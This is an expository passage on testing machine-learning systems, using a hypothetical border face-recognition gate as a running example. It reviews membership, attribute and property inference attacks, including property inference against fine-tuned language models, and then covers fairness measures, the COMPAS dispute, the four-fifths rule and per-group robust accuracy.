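Hardly anyone can afford to train dozens of copies of a large language model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) divides the attacks that avoid this into two kinds. Reference-free attacks use only the target's outputs, for example by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a text and to slightly reworded versions. Reference-based attacks compare the target with another model, because a text to which both assign high probability may just be easy to predict. Reference-based attacks are more precise, but they usually assume that the attacker can get data resembling the target's training set.

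Several of these attacks appeared to work well on test data whose members and non-members could be told apart without the model. Testers working with already trained models had taken members from known training sources and found non-members afterwards. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages from 2023 onwards. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared attacks on this benchmark with methods that used no language model. At a 5% FPR, the best published attack, which had access to a trained model, had a TPR of 43.2%. Checking whether a text mentioned a date in 2023 or later gave 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on which words occurred reached 94.7%.

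Das and colleagues used this method to beat the published attacks on all eight benchmarks they examined. One benchmark used scientific papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March as non-members. Even that gap was too long, because GPT-4 came out in mid-March and its name was about 25 times as common in the March papers. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the measured AUC rose from 0.723 to 0.795 when the non-members came from June 2023 instead of August 2020.

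Despite earlier warnings, *FiMMIA* (2025) still reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examines. It rates one image collection, LAION-MI, as mostly unaffected, yet Das and colleagues had identified 8.9% of that benchmark's members at a 1% FPR using only the captions. The two findings are compatible because *FiMMIA* relies on AUC, which can miss differences in a small number of unusual captions, such as those Das and colleagues exploited.

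Because of these flaws, the benchmarks can't measure whether language models keep their training data private. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test. They trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on random halves of fixed collections of web text. LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when each model trained on its data once, as is common in large training runs. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable, with an AUC of 0.699 at 85 million parameters and 0.553 at 1 billion.

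Repeating the training data made the attack clearly more successful. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data. Training the model twice on half the data, which kept the total amount of text the same, raised the AUC to 0.744. The single-pass results are therefore no reassurance for a company that fine-tunes a model with several passes over a small set of customer emails. A few people's texts can also be fully exposed even when the AUC is modest. The largest of these models is small by current standards.

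Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, in which a model reproduces its training text. An owner who worries that the model will output customers' emails needs a separate test for extraction.

Outside researchers must guess what went into a finished model, but its owners can set aside a random part of the data as non-members before training. They should then try to separate members from non-members without using the model. If a simple word count or a rule about dates can do it, the membership test isn't ready to run.

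## Attribute and property inference: leaks about one person and about the whole dataset

The membership tests were faulty because an attacker could guess membership from word counts or date rules, without using the model. Testers need the same comparison with a model-free attacker for two other privacy attacks, attribute inference and property inference. The result is harder to interpret there because models are supposed to learn general facts about people, and an attacker can use those facts to guess something about one person.

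At the border gate, an attacker using attribute inference already has part of a traveller's record, such as the photograph, surname and age, and tries to infer a missing value, such as nationality. An attacker using property inference tries to learn what share of the training photographs show people of that nationality, rather than anything about an individual traveller.

The names of these attacks vary between papers. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, prefer "distribution inference" for the attack on the whole dataset, and note that some researchers have called it attribute inference.

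### The attribute-inference game

Yeom and colleagues defined attribute inference as a variant of their membership game. The challenger again tosses a coin to pick a member or a non-member, but gives the attacker the record without its sensitive value, along with access to the model. The attacker has to infer the missing value.

The attacker's advantage is the share of correct answers for members minus the share for non-members.

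*Robust Privacy* (2026) traces the idea to a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker knew a patient's background details and dose, and wanted to learn the patient's genetic marker. They could run the model once for each possible marker, see which ones produced the known dose, and favour markers common in the population.

This also works on patients who never contributed to the training data. If a gene affects the dose and the model has learned the connection, anyone can use the model to infer the gene from the dose. In a made-up example, an attacker names the right marker for 75% of both members and non-members with the model, but for only 60% of patients without it. The advantage is zero, so no patient lost anything by contributing a record, but releasing the model raised the attacker's accuracy by 15 points for everyone.

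Researchers disagree about whether those 15 points are a privacy leak. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) cites a 2016 essay by Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, for the view that statistical inference is just science. A study showing that smoking causes cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those who refused to take part, and few people would call that a breach of privacy. Jayaraman and Evans accept this when the attacker could have learned the same statistics elsewhere. They argue that a model can expose people when it reveals statistics that aren't public, and that someone harmed by a correct guess won't care whose records made it possible.

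### Comparing the attack with imputation

To separate the two cases, Jayaraman and Evans compare each attack with imputation, which survey researchers use to fill in missing answers. Like the real attacker, their baseline attacker has complete records of similar people, but it has no access to the model. It trains a separate neural network to predict the missing value from the other fields.

The experiments used two datasets. On 1.7 million US census records, the target model predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000. On 925,000 Texas hospital records, it predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The table shows how often each method inferred the correct value.

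| Method | Uses the model | Census, gender | Census, race | Hospital, gender | Hospital, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | No | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | No | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues' attack | Yes | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Mehnaz and colleagues' attack | Yes | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Imputation weighted by model confidence | Yes | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

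In three of the four columns, both published attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. The 6% for race probably arises because that attack picks whichever value makes the model most confident and ignores how rare that value is.

The combined method in the last row beat imputation by one to five points, which Jayaraman and Evans describe as similar. That is fair for three of the columns, but for gender in the census data the gain was five points and results varied by less than one point between trials, so using the model did improve the inference.

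### When the attacker has little side data

Average accuracy counts harmless guesses as much as harmful ones. Jayaraman and Evans therefore also had the attacker rank 10,000 patients by how likely they were to be Hispanic, and measured precision as the share of the top 100 who actually were. Random guessing would give 28%.

They also introduced a white-box attack. The attacker changes every non-Hispanic patient's ethnicity to Hispanic in the side data and runs all the records through the model. The attacker then finds the ten neurons (the network's internal units) whose activity best separates the records of actual Hispanic patients from the altered ones, and uses those neurons to score the target patients.

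| Complete records the attacker has | Imputation | Black-box attack with imputation | White-box attack with imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Access to the model helps an attacker most when they know little about the population. With 50 records, imputation is no better than chance, and the white-box attack is twice as precise as imputation. With 5,000 records, the attacker gains almost nothing from the model.

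The baseline needs as much care as the attack. In a similar test on the census data, imputation identified Asian people with 55% precision when it had 50 records but only 25% when it had 500. More data shouldn't make imputation less precise, so the 500-record baseline was probably poorly tuned, which makes the white-box attack's 82% look more impressive than it should.

Jayaraman and Evans then tried two defences. They deleted the records of about 39 Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack had exposed and imputation had missed, and retrained the model. About 23 of them remained exposed and 11 others became exposed, so patients can't protect themselves from this attack by withholding their records. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 cut the hospital model's test accuracy from 46% to 30% without clearly reducing the attack's precision, which was 49% for members and 48% for non-members.

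### Replies to the imputation test

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, object that an outsider would rarely have side data that matches a private training set. Mehnaz helped design one of the attacks that did badly in the comparison. On Adult, an older set of census records, two attacks that need no complete records were right 70.0% and 70.6% of the time. Imputation was right 74.5% of the time with matching side data but 65.1% with mismatched data, so which method is more accurate depends on the side data.

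They also argue that an average hides the people most at risk. Their attacker submits the same record with each possible sensitive value and measures how much the model's confidence changes. In groups where these changes differ most between outcomes, the sensitive value and the outcome are usually closely linked, so the attacker's guesses are more reliable. The attacker can find these groups without knowing anyone's sensitive value, and attack only their members.

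On Adult, this raised accuracy to 86.8% for a targeted tenth of the records, against 77.9% for the matching form of imputation. The two results don't cover the same people, because each method selected its own targets. When the attacker chose targets by occupation alone, the scores were 81.7% and 81.5%. The study reports 100% accuracy for 1% of the hospital records, but the researchers had selected the data to make some groups more vulnerable.

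Kabir and colleagues propose mismatched imputation as the baseline and matching imputation as a stricter benchmark. A tester can report both, using matching imputation to check whether the model reveals more than population statistics and mismatched imputation to check whether releasing the model would help a likely attacker.

The same dispute arose over the 2010 US census. According to *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), John Abowd of the Census Bureau argued that a reconstruction attack had shown the published data to be highly vulnerable. But the same attack showed no vulnerability when measured against a baseline of guessing the majority race and ethnicity.

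### ML-Doctor and a second meaning of attribute inference

*ML-Doctor* (2021), by Liu, Wen and colleagues, was an early comparison of membership inference, attribute inference, model stealing and the reconstruction of training inputs. It used five network designs and four image datasets, and didn't cover property inference. Models more vulnerable to membership inference tended to be harder to steal, and differentially private training protected against only some of the attacks. A good score on one privacy test is therefore weak evidence about the others.

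Attribute inference has a different meaning in this line of work, as *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) explains. The attacker takes a model's internal signals for a photograph and trains a second classifier to extract something unrelated to the model's task, such as ethnicity from a model built to recognise eye colour. This would matter if the border agency stored those signals instead of photographs and somebody stole them. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) applies the same baseline rule to stored signals, counting only what they add to an ordinary guess.

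*Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023) describes an attack that infers the hair colour, gender or racial appearance of the named individuals a model was trained to recognise. The attacker needs only black-box access to the model and a separate set of public face photographs.

### How property inference works

Ateniese and colleagues introduced property inference in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), where they inferred the accents of the speakers whose recordings had trained a speech-recognition system. The usual method relies on shadow models. If an attacker wants to know whether 50% or 60% of the gate's training photographs show one nationality, they can proceed as follows:

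1. Collect similar photographs of people whose nationality is known.
2. Train several hundred shadow models on sets with a 50% share, and as many on sets with a 60% share.
3. Describe each model by a list of numbers, such as its parameters or its outputs for a fixed set of inputs.
4. Train another classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell from the list which share a model was trained on.
5. Apply the meta-classifier to the gate's model.

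Using parameters in step 3 causes a problem because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing what the model does. In 2018, Ganju, Wang and colleagues solved this by processing every neuron in a layer the same way and summing the results, so the order no longer matters.

Suri and Evans defined property inference as a game. The trainer tosses a coin to choose between two versions of a public distribution, draws a dataset from the chosen version, and trains a model on it. The attacker, who knows both versions, receives the model and guesses which version the trainer used. The versions may differ in a group's share of the records or in any other statistic, such as the average number of links per node in a network.

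The two datasets must differ only in the property being inferred. Ganju and colleagues reported 97% accuracy at distinguishing census data with 38% women from data with 65%. Suri and Evans reproduced that figure with the original design, where the attacker's data overlapped with the trainer's, and dataset size and the balance of outcomes could change along with the share of women. When they removed these clues, accuracy fell to 62%. A black-box attack that only compared the model's accuracy with that of 50 shadow models for each share did equally well and needed much less computation.

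### Telling a 50% share from a 60% share

To compare attacks on different pairs of shares, Suri and Evans convert an attack's accuracy, ω, into a number of leaked records:

n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(r)

For shares of 50% and 60%, r is 0.83, the larger of 0.5/0.6 and 0.4/0.5. An attack with 95% accuracy gives n ≈ 9, so by this measure the model reveals about as much as nine records drawn from the training distribution.

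This number is much too low for shares so close together. Someone who drew records and counted nationalities would need about 265 to be right 95% of the time. The formula starts from an upper limit on what any test could achieve with n records, and here that limit is far above what any test can actually achieve. Suri and Evans's conclusion that most of their attacks revealed less than a sample of two records would is therefore too reassuring.

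Their attacks would still have struggled with this case. To reach 75% accuracy, they needed a difference of 50 percentage points in the share of women for census records and celebrity photographs, and 20 points for X-rays of hands. It was much easier to detect whether a group was present at all. On the census data, accuracy was close to 100% whenever one of the two versions contained no women or no men. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) treats this as a special case of property inference in which one share is zero. For the gate, an attacker may find it easier to learn whether the supplier used any photographs from asylum applications than how many.

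An attacker can also train the meta-classifier to estimate the share directly. On the X-rays, the typical error was about three percentage points, as good as an estimate from drawing 269 records. That would usually be enough to distinguish 50% from 60%. When estimating the share of white people in the census data, the same method was barely more accurate than always guessing 50%. Suri and Evans couldn't explain why the X-ray models leaked so much more.

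### Why differential privacy doesn't prevent it

Differential privacy for single records does little to hide a dataset's overall composition, which depends on many records. Raising a nationality's share from 50% to 60% in a set of 10,000 photographs means replacing 1,000 of them. If the guarantee for replacing one photograph is ε = 1, the guarantee for replacing 1,000 is only ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection. Suri and Evans add that most differentially private methods are designed to keep overall statistics as accurate as possible, which are the statistics this attacker wants.

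Deleting the nationality field doesn't solve the problem either, because other features are correlated with it. Researchers have proposed "attribute privacy", a guarantee that protects a chosen fact about the dataset. But *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) points out that this guarantee doesn't directly limit an attacker's accuracy in the game, so a tester still has to run the attack.

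### Property inference on language models

Language models can make property inference easier because they generate text that resembles their training data. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models on 6,500 patient-doctor conversations, with female patients in 30%, 50% or 70% of them. In the simplest attack, they had the model continue an opening such as a greeting to the doctor, used GPT-4o to label the patient's gender in each generated text, and estimated the share of women from the counts. Another attack used shadow models to learn how the share of women affects the frequency of certain words.

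The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for Llama 3, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. The first row gives the error of a blind guess.

| Attack | Trained on whole conversations | Trained only to give the doctor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Ask the model for the share | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Count genders in generated text | 1.1 | 14.5 |
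| Word frequencies with shadow models | 3.9 | 8.8 |

Counting was almost exact when the model had been trained to write both sides of the conversation, and 500 generated texts were enough for an error below two percentage points. It was no better than a blind guess when the model had been trained to write only the replies, since patients usually reveal their gender in the question. The word-frequency attack still partly worked in that case, but the attacker needed to know which model the developers had started from. When the attacker used shadow models built from Llama 3 against an older Llama model, the error for a true share of 30% rose from about 7 points to 20, the same as guessing 50%.

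*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested a defence that trains finished models to generate equal numbers of male and female patients, whatever the training data contained. For the older Llama model, trained on whole conversations, the counting attack's error rose from 3.5 points to at least 13.6, about the same as a blind guess or worse. The word-frequency attack's error rose from 3.3 points to only 7 or 8, so the model was still leaking. Against one version of the defence, rewording the prompts brought the counting attack's error down to 7.6 points. An adaptive attacker could reduce the error further by applying the same defence to the shadow models, and a tester should try this before relying on the defence.

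### When a dataset's property is a secret

Any useful model reveals something about its training data, so the owner has to name the facts that need protection. Huang and colleagues (2025) give the examples of a company that doesn't want competitors to know it mainly serves poorer customers, and a hospital that fears stigma if people learn how many of its patients have HIV. They add that such facts are often unrelated to the model's task, so they are easier to hide without making the model less useful.

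Some facts about training data shouldn't be secret. If the gate's training photographs contain very few people of one nationality, the supplier may prefer to hide this, but the border agency and the travellers have good reason to know. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that their defence could conceal demographic bias in training data. The owner should therefore ask who benefits from secrecy before agreeing to protect a property. Once the supplier has published the share of each nationality, there is no need to test whether an attacker can infer it.

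### What the specification must name

The numbers in this example for the gate are illustrative:

| | Attribute inference | Property inference |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Whether a person holds a certain nationality | That nationality's share of the training photographs |
| Side data | Each target's photograph, surname and age, and 500 complete records of other people | 10,000 labelled public photographs and the supplier's training method |
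| Baseline | The best guess from the same side data, without the model | The nationality's published share of travellers |
| Metric | Precision among the 1,000 most confident guesses | Average error over models trained with several known shares |
| Threshold | At most 5 points above the baseline | At least 90% of the baseline's error |

The specification should also state whether the attacker can see the model's internals. In Jayaraman and Evans's hospital test, access to the internals added 17 points of precision for an attacker with 50 complete records, but only 4 points for one with 5,000. That test used the top 100 guesses, which is too few to enforce a five-point limit. At a precision of about 50%, the standard error is five points for 100 guesses and 1.6 points for 1,000.

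Testers should report attribute-inference results separately for members and non-members. If the attack does better on members, deleting records or adding differential privacy may help. If it does equally well on both and beats the baseline, the model is revealing facts about the population, and the owner will have to restrict access to the model or change what it learns.

A property inference test can mislead if it covers only one share of the property in the training data. Asking Llama 3 for the share of women gave an error of four percentage points when the true share was 50%, but 16 to 18 points when it was 30% or 70%. The supplier therefore has to train extra models on data with different shares for the test, and the owner should include that cost in the contract.

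## Bias requirements: choosing the groups, the measure and the tolerance

The gate may reject travellers of one nationality more often than others if few of its training photographs show people of that nationality. Testers can check for this by comparing the gate's errors between groups, once the border agency has chosen the groups, the measure and the largest gap it will accept.

### Three meanings of bias

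The US Defense Department's guidance on testing models separates three things that people call bias: unfair treatment, unrepresentative data, and statistical error in a consistent direction. A gate treats older travellers unfairly if it turns them away three times as often as younger ones. Test photographs are unrepresentative if they include a smaller share of older people than the arrivals hall does. Similarity scores that are 0.05 too low for everybody are a statistical error.

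Each can occur without the others. If 4% of travellers are over 75, a training set in which 4% of the photographs show people over 75 is representative, but it may still contain too few such photographs for the model to learn how faces change in old age. An error that is the same for everyone may do no harm once the agency lowers the threshold by the same amount.

NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that the statistical meaning of bias doesn't cover the full range of risks. It adds that US regulators and courts had no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias in areas such as consumer finance, housing and employment, so an owner can't just look up the right measure. A bias requirement should describe what happens to people. If the model fails the requirement, the make-up of the data is a likely cause to investigate.

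### The common measures, on one set of counts

The measures are easier to compare on a model that predicts something about people. Suppose the border agency has a second model, which picks travellers for a baggage search. To test it, officers search 1,000 travellers from each of two groups, whatever the model recommends, so the agency knows who was carrying undeclared goods. The counts are invented:

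| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying undeclared goods, flagged by the model | 400 | 160 |
| Carrying undeclared goods, missed | 100 | 40 |
| Carrying nothing, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Carrying nothing, not flagged | 400 | 760 |

In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags a traveller, Y = 1 means the traveller has undeclared goods, G is the group, and S is the model's score. Each measure requires a probability to be the same for every group.

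- Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G). The model flags the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G) and Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G). The false-positive rate and the true-positive rate are both equal, and therefore so is the miss rate.
- Equal precision, or predictive parity: Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G). A flag is equally likely to be right in each group.
- Calibration: Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G), for every score s. The same score means the same risk in each group.

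The search model meets one of the four:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 50% flagged | 20% flagged | No |
| Equalised odds | 20% false positives, 20% missed | 5% false positives, 20% missed | No |
| Equal precision | 80% of flags right | 80% of flags right | Yes |
| Calibration | 80% risk if flagged, 20% if not | 80% risk if flagged, 5% if not | No |

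In the calibration row, "flagged" and "not flagged" are the only two scores. A model with more than two scores would need a calibration check at each one.

A model that made no mistakes would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it would also fail demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds partly for this reason, since a perfect model always satisfies it. Demographic parity makes more sense where an owner wants or is legally required to accept the same proportion of each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives employment and admissions as examples, but finds the measure hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend.

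### Why the measures conflict

The search model's developers can't fix the failure on false positives without breaking something else. Chouldechova's argument needs only a little arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group that really has undeclared goods, and let FNR be the miss rate. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. If its precision is PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of innocent people, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

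FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Both groups have a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the formula gives

- group A: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%
- group B: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%

Any model with this precision and this miss rate will have these false-positive rates, however its developers trained it. If they cut group A's false-positive rate to 5% and kept the miss rate the same, 94% of flags in group A would be correct, compared with 80% in group B. A flagged traveller from group B would then be more than three times as likely to be innocent as one from group A. Raising group B's false-positive rate to 20% instead would be worse, because half of that group's flags would be wrong.

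Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on where the owner sets the threshold. They use a stricter form of calibration, in which 30% of the people who score 0.3 must turn out to be positive, and so on for every score. They also require the average score of innocent people, x, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of guilty people, y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so in the search example

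0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the model scores every innocent traveller 0 and every guilty one 1. Unless the base rates are equal, only a perfect model can meet all three conditions.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs are relevant to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Other researchers found that the score was well calibrated.

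Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. Within two years, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the formula would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. The imbalance remained at a higher threshold for "high risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

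### Ways out of the conflict

Owners can relax equalised odds to equal opportunity, also defined by Hardt and colleagues, which requires only equal true-positive rates. The search model satisfies it, with an 80% true-positive rate in both groups, and also has equal precision. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity where misses are a greater worry for fairness than false alarms. In baggage searches, false alarms are the greater worry because innocent travellers are the ones with grounds for complaint. Requiring equal false-positive rates would protect them better, but the agency would have to accept unequal precision or unequal miss rates.

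Near-equality may also be enough, but the formula shows how good the model must be. If the agency wants equal precision, a 20% miss rate in both groups and false-positive rates within 1.7 percentage points of each other, precision must be at least 97%. An agency can do this calculation before testing starts to check whether any supplier is likely to meet its requirements.

Another option is to choose the measure by the harm that each error does. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Such a ratio doesn't show that the harms fall on different people, future victims for a miss and the defendant for a false alarm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, also used the Broward County data and found that the trade-off between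 fairness constraints and public safety can be large in practice. Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, count at least six kinds of fairness and describe trade-offs among them and with accuracy. In most real populations, a supplier therefore cannot meet an owner's request for a model that is "fair by all accepted measures".

The last reply is that the base rates may be wrong. If officers have always searched group A more often, they'll have found more undeclared goods there, and the agency's records will exaggerate the difference between the groups. Calibration against those records would preserve the exaggeration. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) distinguishes the trait that matters from the data that stand in for it, and makes the choice of measure depend on whether the data represent the trait accurately. Someone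 who thinks the groups really are alike, and that the data misrepresent them, has a good argument for demographic parity, but someone who trusts the data doesn't. The agency can settle part of the disagreement by searching a random sample of travellers, as in the example.

### From harms to a number

The choice of measure is simpler for the gate. Testers can't measure its precision in real use because nobody knows how many impostors are in each group. But they can measure how often it rejects genuine travellers and how often it accepts impostors, and compare both rates between groups.

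The two errors harm different people. A traveller whom the gate wrongly rejects loses time and may feel humiliated in front of a queue. An impostor whom the gate wrongly accepts harms the country and the passport's owner. If the gate is bad at telling apart the faces of people from one region, passports stolen from them are the most useful to a criminal. A bias requirement that covers only wrongful rejections would miss this difference between groups.

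Chouldechova's study suggests a way to convert a gap in error rates into a harm that people can judge. If everyone the model flags gets one penalty and everyone else gets a lesser one, the average penalty for innocent people differs between two groups by the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the penalties. In the search example, where the gap is 15 percentage points, innocent travellers in group A lose nine minutes more on average than those in group B if a search takes an hour. An agency that would accept a difference of one minute needs a gap of at most 1.7 points, the figure used above. The average understates the grievance, because 15 more innocent travellers in every 100 lose a whole hour in group A than in group B.

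The requirement must also specify whether the limit is a difference or a ratio. If the gate wrongly rejects 1% of younger travellers and 3% of older ones, the difference is two percentage points but the ratio is three. When errors are rare, a system can easily meet a limit on the difference even if one group's error rate is several times another's, so an owner should normally set both limits.

Testing one attribute at a time can miss differences between groups defined by several attributes. Imagine equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women, whom the gate wrongly rejects 1%, 3%, 3% and 1% of the time. Men and women then both have an average rate of 2%, as do younger and older people. Testers who compare the sexes and then the ages would find no difference, although the gate wrongly rejects younger women three times as often as younger men. They have to compare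 combinations of age and sex to see it. Five age bands, two sexes and six categories of skin tone make 60 groups, so a test with 10,000 travellers would have an average of about 167 people in each, which limits how small a difference it can detect.

### How teams arrive at these requirements

Many teams don't set bias requirements. Few of the practitioners Bieringer and colleagues interviewed named fairness among their company's goals. *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* describes a 2021 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, where participants from companies, universities and government complained that problem descriptions were often unclear and that engineers needed clear requirements to know what to look for. They also said that companies found it difficult to build suitable test data, especially for fairness and bias, and suggested that government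 could help. One panel advised measuring what matters instead of what is easy to measure. These are the opinions of invited experts and don't show how common the problems are, but they are consistent with the interviews.

The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* gives state agencies a fixed sequence of steps. They identify the protected groups for their own context, define what success means for each group, and only then collect data and divide it by group. They then calculate fairness measures, check statistical significance and examine intersections of groups. They record the results in a "model card", a standard summary of a model. Choosing the groups and defining success before collecting data is sensible, because a team that starts from its existing data will tend to choose groups that are already labelled. But intersections come too late,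 because an agency that first considers older women at step six, for example, will probably have very few photographs of them.

Travellers and their representatives can react to counts like those in the search table, which show how many people in each group would lose an hour and how many smugglers would get through. Few of them will have a view on equalised odds, so the names of the measures are a poor starting point for discussion. The owner can instead show them two or three versions of the table for different thresholds and record which one they prefer and why. The testers can then translate the answer into a measure and a limit.

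### The four-fifths rule

Teams that want a ready-made number often take it from American employment law. The employer in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The US Supreme Court held that such practices can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, a doctrine known as disparate impact.

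The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) works through a case with selection rates of 6% and 58%, which give a ratio of 10.3%, far below 80%.

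Software developers have turned the four-fifths rule into a general test of fairness, sometimes with a percentage other than 80. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that this misreads the law. The rule's text allows smaller differences to count if they are statistically and practically significant, or if an employer has discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference can be legal if the employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless the applicant shows that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A ratio calculated from a test set therefore can't establish whether a practice is legal.

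The rule also works poorly for systems that rarely reject anyone. The gate that wrongly rejects 1% of younger travellers and 3% of older ones accepts 99% and 97%, so the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.98 and it passes, even though it wrongly rejects older travellers three times as often. The 80% limit was meant for hiring, where employers may turn away most applicants, and has no particular authority at a border.

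Even in hiring, its status is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that they make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, which pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. It cited the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court. The opinion would treat statistical differences only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. It doesn't cover age discrimination claims, which fall under another statute.

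According to the opinion, even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Adjusting a model to meet a fairness limit could therefore create a legal risk. For example, an employer trying to reduce its legal risk might retrain a hiring model until its ratio reached 0.8, and the retraining itself could expose it to a claim of intentional discrimination.

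The federal government has since retreated further. The government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act, planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal was with the White House for review by late October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

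The underlying law hasn't changed. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that disparate impact is written into the statute, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Rescission would leave employers liable but without the accepted method of showing that a test is valid. A growing number of states and cities also require bias audits of automated hiring tools. The Supreme Court could change more than the EEOC can. It has agreed to hear a school-admissions case about disparate-impact evidence, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the case could affect employment law too.

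Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defends the doctrine as one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account for automated hiring. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the law's basic question, whether a screening device measures what the job requires, applies to software as well as it did to intelligence tests. That question is worth including in a specification whatever the courts decide. A ratio below 0.8 is a reasonable trigger for asking it, but 0.8 is a poor threshold for passing a model.

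### Robust accuracy by group

The measures so far describe a model that is not under attack. To account for attacks, testers can calculate robust accuracy separately for each group. A requirement might set both a minimum for the worst-off group and a maximum difference between groups.

Two groups can have the same clean accuracy and very different robust accuracy. Suppose the gate opens at a similarity score of 0.70, and genuine travellers typically score 0.90 in one group and 0.75 in the other. Without interference, the gate opens for both. An attack that lowers every score by 0.10 shuts out the typical member of the second group but still lets in the typical member of the first. Someone who wanted to keep a particular group out, or to embarrass the agency, could exploit such a weakness, for instance by dimming a lamp so that the camera fails mainly on darker skin. The agency should state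 in the threat model whether it considers this a realistic goal.

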